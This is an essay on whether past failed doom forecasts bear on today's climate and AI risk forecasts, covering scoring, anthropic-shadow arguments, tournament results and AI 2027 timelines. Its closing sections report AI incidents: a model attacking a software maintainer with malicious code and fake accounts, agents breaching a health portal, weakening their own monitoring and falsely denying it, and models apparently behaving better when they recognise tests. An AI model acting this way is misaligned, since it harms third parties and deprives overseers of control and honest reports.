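Mueller complains, correctly, that today's alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau, who lost credibility as years passed without the nuclear war he had flatly predicted. Their caginess makes their forecasts much harder to test. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events a 10% chance, there is still a 12% chance that none of them will happen (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). It takes 44 such forecasts for that chance to fall to 1%.

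| Stated chance of catastrophe | Failures in a row before luck is at most a 1% explanation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |

The record therefore counts heavily against anyone who was nearly certain, as Morgenthau was, and as Ehrlich was at least on the first page of his book. It is little evidence about forecasts of 10%, because hardly any of the old forecasters gave numbers like that. Today's forecasters can't supply the 44 cases by themselves either, because a proper test would need 44 different dangers. If 44 researchers each put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, they will all turn out right or wrong together, so their forecasts count as one case.

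Some present forecasts are much bolder. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a figure of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A table in Shendruk's article gives more than 95% for Yudkowsky, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and "more than 0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman's figure is compatible with any outcome. If Yampolskiy's forecast had a deadline and people outlived it, that one outcome would be 9,000 times more probable on a forecast of 10% than on his.

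Shendruk calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that averaging the hunches of 169 forecasters, as the 2022 tournament did, only produces another hunch. She's right that nobody has measured anything, but a hunch can be scored if it comes with a date. She misstates Hubinger's date as 2030. He wrote "within the next decade", so a reader who relied on her would count his forecast as failed six years too early.

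Scoring also works oddly for forecasts of extinction. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast of 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The worried forecaster scores better in the right-hand column, but nobody survives there to compare the scores, so any comparison a person can make will favor the sceptic. That lead is no stronger evidence than survival itself, which was certain on a forecast of 0% and had a 90% chance on a forecast of 10%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now be 53% confident in the sceptic's. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts may be reasonable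 over one year or even five, but that beyond five years their accuracy is so hard to estimate that they are almost useless for policy. Hubinger's forecast covers ten years, so his predictions about next year would be a better guide to whether to trust him.

### Predictions nobody could have recorded

Some people think the whole record of failed doom predictions is unreliable because it can't include any that came true. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people can only look back on a world that didn't end, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* calls this looking at the past through "alive-tinted glasses". It's a kind of survivorship effect, like judging how dangerous a war was by interviewing only people who survived it.

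The academic version comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars rather than failed prophets. Its example is an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. The first column below shows what would happen on a thousand planets like that. The second shows a thousand calmer planets, where the chance of an eruption is 10%.

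| After a million years | Dangerous planets | Calmer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, no survivors | 450 | 90 |

On the dangerous planets, 550 still have inhabitants, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, 5.5 times higher. Ćirković and colleagues call the hidden part of history the anthropic shadow, and conclude that people who rely on their own planet's past will underestimate the danger, with larger errors for deadlier events. They write that we should have "no confidence" in estimates drawn from history if the event would certainly kill everyone.

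Ćirković and colleagues limit their argument to hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors, that are still poorly understood, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth avoids the problem. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies because those explosions would not have prevented anyone on Earth from counting them. Ćirković and colleagues also say that deep history is generally little help with dangers people have created, so their argument was not meant to cover most entries on a list of failed doom predictions.

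### Why survival still counts as evidence

The first column shows what survivors will see if their planet is dangerous, but people are trying to find out which kind of planet they live on.

If you are alive and find no trace of an eruption, your planet could be any of the 1,400 in the top row. Of those, 900 are calm, so the chance that yours is calm has risen from 50% to 64%. A Martian who was never in danger and saw no eruption on your planet through a telescope would also get 900 out of 1,400. Your answers match because removing the bottom row, which is the anthropic shadow, doesn't change the counts in the top row.

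Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, proves this for any number of periods. If *P* is the chance of an eruption in each period and *Q* the chance of surviving one, the probability of *k* eruptions in *n* periods, with survivors every time, is

[*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *P*ᵏ(1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ.

Only the last factor concerns survival, and it doesn't contain *P*, so it cancels when you compare one value of *P* with another. That leaves the formula for the probability of getting *k* heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Thomas agrees that survivors of a given level of danger will have seen unusually few eruptions. But survivors are also more common where eruptions are rare (910 calm planets in the table still have inhabitants, against 550 dangerous ones), and the two effects cancel exactly. According to Thomas, Ćirković and colleagues left out the second effect.

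*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on the same forum, argues for this conclusion with a thought experiment about two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other only once. You pick one at random, pull the trigger with it pointed at your head, and survive. If survival were not evidence, because you could never have observed the alternative, you would have no idea which gun you were holding and no reason to keep it for a second round. But at the start, a person who plans to swap guns has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because one of the shots must come from the deadly gun, while a person who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance. An outside observer would therefore bet on the person who keeps the gun.

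The argument is not quite settled. When the forum discussed Thomas's paper in a thread also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Scott Alexander asked whether it was simply applying the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle on which your own existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the shadow does vanish if you accept that principle. Thomas says you don't have to accept it. The proof requires only that people match their confidence to the known chances in ordinary situations, as they do with coins, though Thomas expects some philosophers to object even to that.

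*Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the shadow comes back only if you assume that the universe contains a great many inhabited planets, and that you should treat yourself as randomly chosen from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as you do. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens, and nobody has given a good reason for leaving out everyone who lived earlier or later.

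The dispute affects how we judge the safety of particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered the fear that an accelerator might destroy the Earth, or even the universe, by disturbing the vacuum of space. They answered that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions here and on the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without harm. Ćirković and colleagues say this should be "no comfort", since no one could have observed the other outcome, but if Thomas is right, it should reassure us greatly.

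Today's forecasters therefore also can't use survivorship to excuse earlier forecasters. A failed prediction of certain extinction counts fully against the person who made it, even though nobody would have survived to see it come true.

### Disasters that leave witnesses

Survivorship doesn't matter for most of the failed predictions usually listed. Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths in a world of 3.5 billion people, so billions would have been alive to record the disaster if he had been right. The same is true of peak oil, acid rain and the year 2000 bug. *Memetic Judo #1* raises survivorship only against the argument that predictions of *extinction* have always failed.

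*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* tries to extend the effect to any disaster that would leave far fewer people, such as a nuclear war. By its reasoning, if a war killed nine people in ten, most observers would be in histories where it hadn't happened. But the survivors would know about the war and would presumably remember who had predicted it. The argument also treats you as a random pick from all the observers in all possible histories, the same kind of assumption that caused the problem above.

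A process that could cause extinction usually leaves traces when it falls short. Suppose a kind of disaster kills everyone one time in ten, and otherwise kills a large part of humanity. For each extinction that we could not have observed, there should be about nine catastrophes that people survived and recorded. One reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* raised this objection, arguing that scientists know of few, if any, near misses for total extinction.

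Nuclear war is different because there have been several near misses, including the false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983. These near misses are evidence that the danger was real, and people can weigh them without any theory about observers.

Survivors can even check one sort of extinction forecast directly. Jonathan Schell's 1982 bestseller, *The Fate of the Earth*, said, in Mueller's summary, that people would "soon" have to choose between extinction and ridding the world of nuclear weapons. If that had been right, anyone still alive by now should be living in a world without them, but about 12,000 nuclear warheads remain.

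### How high the natural risk can be

How long humans have survived is evidence that limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes can be. If the chance of extinction is a constant *μ* per year, the probability of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At one chance in a thousand per year, a species would almost never reach 200,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least that long.

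In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) call an extinction rate unlikely if it would make humanity's survival less than a tenth as probable as a negligible rate would, and all but impossible if it would make survival less than a millionth as probable.

| Track record | Standard | Natural risk per year is below | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
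| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| All human species, 2 million years | One in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

Laplace's rule gives a similar answer. If each of the last 2,000 centuries counts as one failure, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 2,002, or 0.05%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow could have misled them. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species able to date its own fossils will find a long history, even if extinction is common. They found that this effect is usually very small. If extinction were common, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly be those that did so unusually fast, and they would find a short history. In the simplest model, the upper limits on the extinction rate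 rise by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop. The limits fail only if it is practically impossible for science to develop early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that, because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 100,000 years before the rest of humanity. Thomas thinks the original limits don't need even this correction.

Other evidence is consistent with this. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

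The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and AI. Some natural dangers have also grown, since new diseases can now spread by plane. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to carry a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, and possibly 870 times. They think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, and give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit. But the one-in-a-thousand figure and Kennedy's estimate are both guesses, and Kennedy's is the kind of hunch that Shendruk objects to.

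Hubinger's estimate is a little over 1% a year, about 900 times the middle limit in the table. That ratio is a good measure of how extraordinary his claim is, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the formula behind the limit is nearly useless for anything new. Under the one-in-ten standard, the highest annual risk consistent with surviving for *t* years is roughly 2.3/*t*. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which rules out only an average extinction risk from them above about 3% a year. Nobody has built superintelligent AI, so *t* is zero and the formula sets no limit on its risk.

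## Whether AI and climate forecasts share the faults of the failed ones

We have no record of survival for AI, so we can judge a forecast about it only by its reasoning. The people who forecast famine and oil shortage underestimated new technology, the new supply that high prices would bring, and people's ability to adapt. Today's forecasters of climate and AI catastrophe may or may not be making the same mistakes.

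| Question | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do forecasters assume that technology stands still? | Some did, about coal | Not about AI itself, but sometimes about defenses against it |
| Can high prices bring substitutes? | Only partly, since polluters seldom pay for the damage | No, because high prices pay for more AI |
| Is there time to adapt? | Decades, for most effects | Perhaps only months |
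| Does harm show early, and can people undo it? | It shows early, but much of it lasts for centuries | Small harms show early, but nobody could undo a takeover |
| Has anyone observed the mechanism? | Yes for warming, no for collapse | Some of the steps, on a small scale |
| Do experts agree? | On warming, but not on collapse | No |

### The record of climate models

All 48 expired forecasts of climate catastrophe that Rode and Fischbeck collected had failed. Scientists' temperature forecasts have done much better. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested 17 projections of average global surface temperature, and ten closely matched what happened. According to NASA, which developed some of the models, the projections date from 1970 to 2007, and the comparison ran to the end of 2017.

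The other seven could have missed because the modelers misjudged how much greenhouse gas people would release, or because they miscalculated how much warming a given amount would cause. To test the calculation separately, Hausfather and colleagues divided each projected warming by the extra heating the modelers had assumed, and did the same with the observed figures. Suppose modelers expected 1.5 watts of extra heating per square meter and calculated 0.9°C of warming, but the real figures were 1.0 watt and 0.6°C. The forecast would be 50% too high, but both ratios would be 0.6°C per watt, so the modelers had the physics right.

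With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were "indistinguishable from what actually occurred", as Hausfather puts it in Aclima's *Climate models have accurately predicted global heating, study finds*. James Hansen's 1988 projection shows why the correction matters. He considerably overestimated warming in his middle scenario, largely because he expected people to release more methane and CFCs than they did. CFCs trap heat as well as destroying ozone, so the ozone treaty helped make his forecast too high.

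The earliest projections were the hardest to get right. By 2007 anyone could have done fairly well by extending the previous thirty years in a straight line, but in 1970 the Earth had been cooling slightly for a generation, so a scientist who predicted warming had to rely on physics. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 calculation for carbon dioxide, one of the 17, failed because it gave too little warming.

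Later checks have been less favorable. In 2022 Hausfather and four colleagues warned in *Nature* that some of the newest models were predicting too much warming. Two years later Gavin Schmidt, who had worked on the 2020 study, wrote in the same journal that models could not fully explain why 2023 had been so warm. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2019) also acknowledge uncertainty about how strongly the Earth responds to carbon dioxide. The usual estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming, and the top of that range would be much worse than the bottom.

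### From a warmer world to a collapse

None of the 17 projections includes farms, governments or wars. A forecaster who predicts that rising temperatures will lead to the collapse of civilization has to add assumptions about harvests, migration and politics, much like those Ehrlich made about India. The projections' good record on temperature supports only the warming part of such a forecast.

There is also good evidence that people adapt. The World Meteorological Organization found that deaths from weather disasters fell from about 170 a day in the 1970s and 1980s to about 40 a day in the 2010s, although recorded disasters increased. Some researchers also repeated Ehrlich's mistake about technology. In the 2010s, their business-as-usual scenario was often one in which the world burned several times as much coal and warmed by more than 4°C by 2100. Solar power then became cheap, and in 2025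 the United Nations expected about 2.8°C of warming under existing policies.

The best argument for worrying anyway is that climate change lacks some of the safeguards that prevented famine. A hungry country pays more for wheat, but the owners of a coal power station usually pay little or nothing for the warming it causes, so prices give them little reason to stop. The carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, so people can't wait for the damage and then reverse it. And new technology doesn't always arrive when people need it. Forecasters in 2022 expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

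The forecast of continued warming has few of the faults of Ehrlich's predictions, unlike a claim that civilization will collapse by a given year, which has most of them. Other forecasts fall between these two. They predict serious harm, such as flooded coasts and failed harvests in hot countries, but not collapse, so the failed dates on Rode and Fischbeck's list are little evidence against them.

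### Prices, technology and time in AI forecasts

High prices eased the shortages of food and oil, but high prices for AI add to any danger it poses, because the more customers pay, the more companies can spend on stronger systems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies were earning $100 billion by July. If Recht is right that AI scenarios are closer to plans than to forecasts, the companies can increasingly afford to carry them out.

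Customers dislike software that lies to them or deletes their files, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the misbehavior customers notice, but less reason to look for misbehavior nobody has noticed.

AI forecasters have seldom assumed that AI would stand still, but some have still underestimated its progress. In her 2020 analysis, Ajeya Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The true figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective by Alexander that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But forecasters may be repeating Ehrlich's mistake of underestimating defenses. Many of them know about alignment research but doubt that it will be ready, much as Ehrlich knew about the new wheat but doubted that it would be enough. They may be right, but the research is unfinished, and AI systems may speed it up.

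The strongest reason to think AI is different is that people might have very little time to respond. After scientists found the ozone hole, governments took two years to sign a treaty and about another ten to make it strong enough. If AI went from matching the best researchers to outclassing everyone within a year, a treaty negotiated at that speed would come far too late. The pace of AI progress therefore matters, and several groups of forecasters have track records on it that anyone can check.

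### The existential risk tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of them AI specialists, tried to persuade one another. They first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

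Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates below. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
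| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. Even the AI experts' estimates were far below that of Hubinger, who gives more than 10% by 2036. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million. No count of past failures could justify a figure that low, so it must rest on a belief that AI could not become dangerous enough by then. But when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

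Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction. That could mean better forecasters worry less, but the method rewards people for knowing what their colleagues think. The superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years.

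The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. About half of the experts dropped out. Members of the public also gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Nobody has shown how much the wording affects experts, but it probably has some effect.

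### What the forecasters got wrong

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to each of four results that AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
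| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results was between two and four times more probable on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters'. Any one of these ratios is a fairer measure of how strongly the results favor the experts than the combined ratio of about 65, which assumes that the results were independent, because the same advances in language models produced all four.

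The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that every trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried they were. Neither worried nor calm forecasters can therefore cite the tournament as proof of better judgment.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the people most concerned about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Their suggested explanation is that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't soon be proved wrong. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much stronger would show the same pattern, and the tournament results don't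 show which explanation is right.

Others besides Pinker and deBoer were too confident about what AI could not do. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had expected faster progress than most, but had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

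The quotation from Marcus was hand-picked, as were the clippings in *Wrong Again*. The tournament is better evidence, because its organizers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers. Forecasters have also done well on some measures. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were close on four of five tests and much too low on the fifth, which measured hacking. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

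This record is a reason to doubt the argument that AI is safe because it will never be able to do some particular thing. But a machine doesn't have to want to harm anyone to solve problems that people expected to remain unsolved until 2054.

### The record of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, already had a forecasting record. In 2021 he published an essay on how he thought AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it close to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog, also helped write *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly verdict, but the 2021 essay is still online to check.

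In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario. On measurable predictions, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, and the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their forecast. They judged themselves more harshly than did an outsider who, in *Checking in on AI-2027*, thought in autumn 2025 that progress was only about a month behind.

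The scenario's most important prediction was also its least accurate. It predicted that AI would speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, which would speed up research further. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted. Without a large speedup, there would be no explosion in AI capabilities in 2027, however accurate the scenario's revenue forecast was.

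The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 it adopted a new model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

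Ehrlich only moved the dates of his predicted famines later, as each deadline approached. Forecasters who move a date in both directions are at least responding to evidence, but large changes within a year also show how uncertain the date is. Estimates of ozone loss rose and fell in a similar way before 1985.

The main reason for the November change was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed now came from AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had raised the pace to about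 1.7 times the old one. That would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

The estimate depends heavily on METR's assumptions. When METR used other ways of measuring how hard the tests were, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be only about 1.08. The published report also leaves out the evidence for one of its main conclusions, that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the change.

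### Criticism of the models behind it

The original timeline model had a mathematical weakness. In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized it at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the model starts from how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It then assumes that this length keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, all the doublings there could ever be take

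*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T* months.

So in the model, AI reaches tasks of infinite length in a fixed time, whatever task length it starts from. Suppose *T* is five months and the goal is a task that takes a person a month. Starting from one-hour tasks, AI gets there in about 27 months. Starting from one-minute tasks, it needs only about 11 months more, whereas with steady doublings it would need nearly 30 more. The assumed shape of the curve therefore determines much of what measurements should determine. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagreed about this assumption and that it could lead to "vastly different predictions". They have since added other methods.

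Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. The task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times those at which AI succeeds four times out of five inside these companies. Naam puts the real length at OpenAI at about 12 minutes. This seriously challenges the use of test results as a measure of useful work. But employees may give AI vague tasks that a test would never include, and Naam has little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

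Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first accepted METR's findings but later doubted them. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40%, which by the same method implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic had also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out.

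Tadepalli's other objection would hold even if METR's findings were correct. METR studied how fast AI is improving AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need years of data from factories, hospitals and battlefields before it could outdo people there, so the study is not evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and argues that past predictive failures "are not what is important" because what matters is what happens next. Past failures don't change the danger itself, but readers who can't assess METR's methods still have to decide whom to believe, and past forecasts are one of the few things they can check.

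### Why being right about capabilities is not enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has divided the argument for catastrophe from AI by 2070 into steps, most of which Hadshar quotes. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
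| It is much harder to build AI that won't seek power than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into a permanent loss of human control and an existential catastrophe | About 38% |

Multiplying all five probabilities gives about 5%. (Carlsmith has since raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) If the forecasters of fast progress are completely right, the first two steps become certain and the result rises to about 10%, not quite double the original estimate. It rises no further because forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't test the other three steps.

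Incidents in 2026 are evidence about the third and fourth steps. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, though it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful.

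Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) misbehaving. One agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the system that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

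These cases matter because they provide examples of what people could previously only argue might happen, that a capable AI would deceive its makers or interfere with their supervision. Chemists were in a somewhat similar position in 1974, when they knew from laboratory work that chlorine destroys ozone but had not seen it happen in the stratosphere. But they could calculate how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy, whereas nobody can calculate how much more dangerous an AI becomes as it gets more capable.

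The incidents were also far from catastrophic. People found out about them and stayed in control, and the damage was small. An agent that weakens its monitoring to finish a job may have no lasting aim of its own, let alone a plan to seize power. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognized the test.

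There is no comparable evidence about the last step. Tournament participants who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that people would defend themselves and an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Worried participants replied that it could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has thought of, and might need to succeed only once. The doubters are right that killing everyone is much harder than killing many, which is why both groups gave lower figures for extinction than for catastrophe. But a worried forecaster can accept that and still expect people to lose control for good.

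After the tournament, the institute asked participants how their forecasts would change if AI able to replace human workers arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before both groups made this assumption and six times after, so most of their disagreement was about what such an AI would do.
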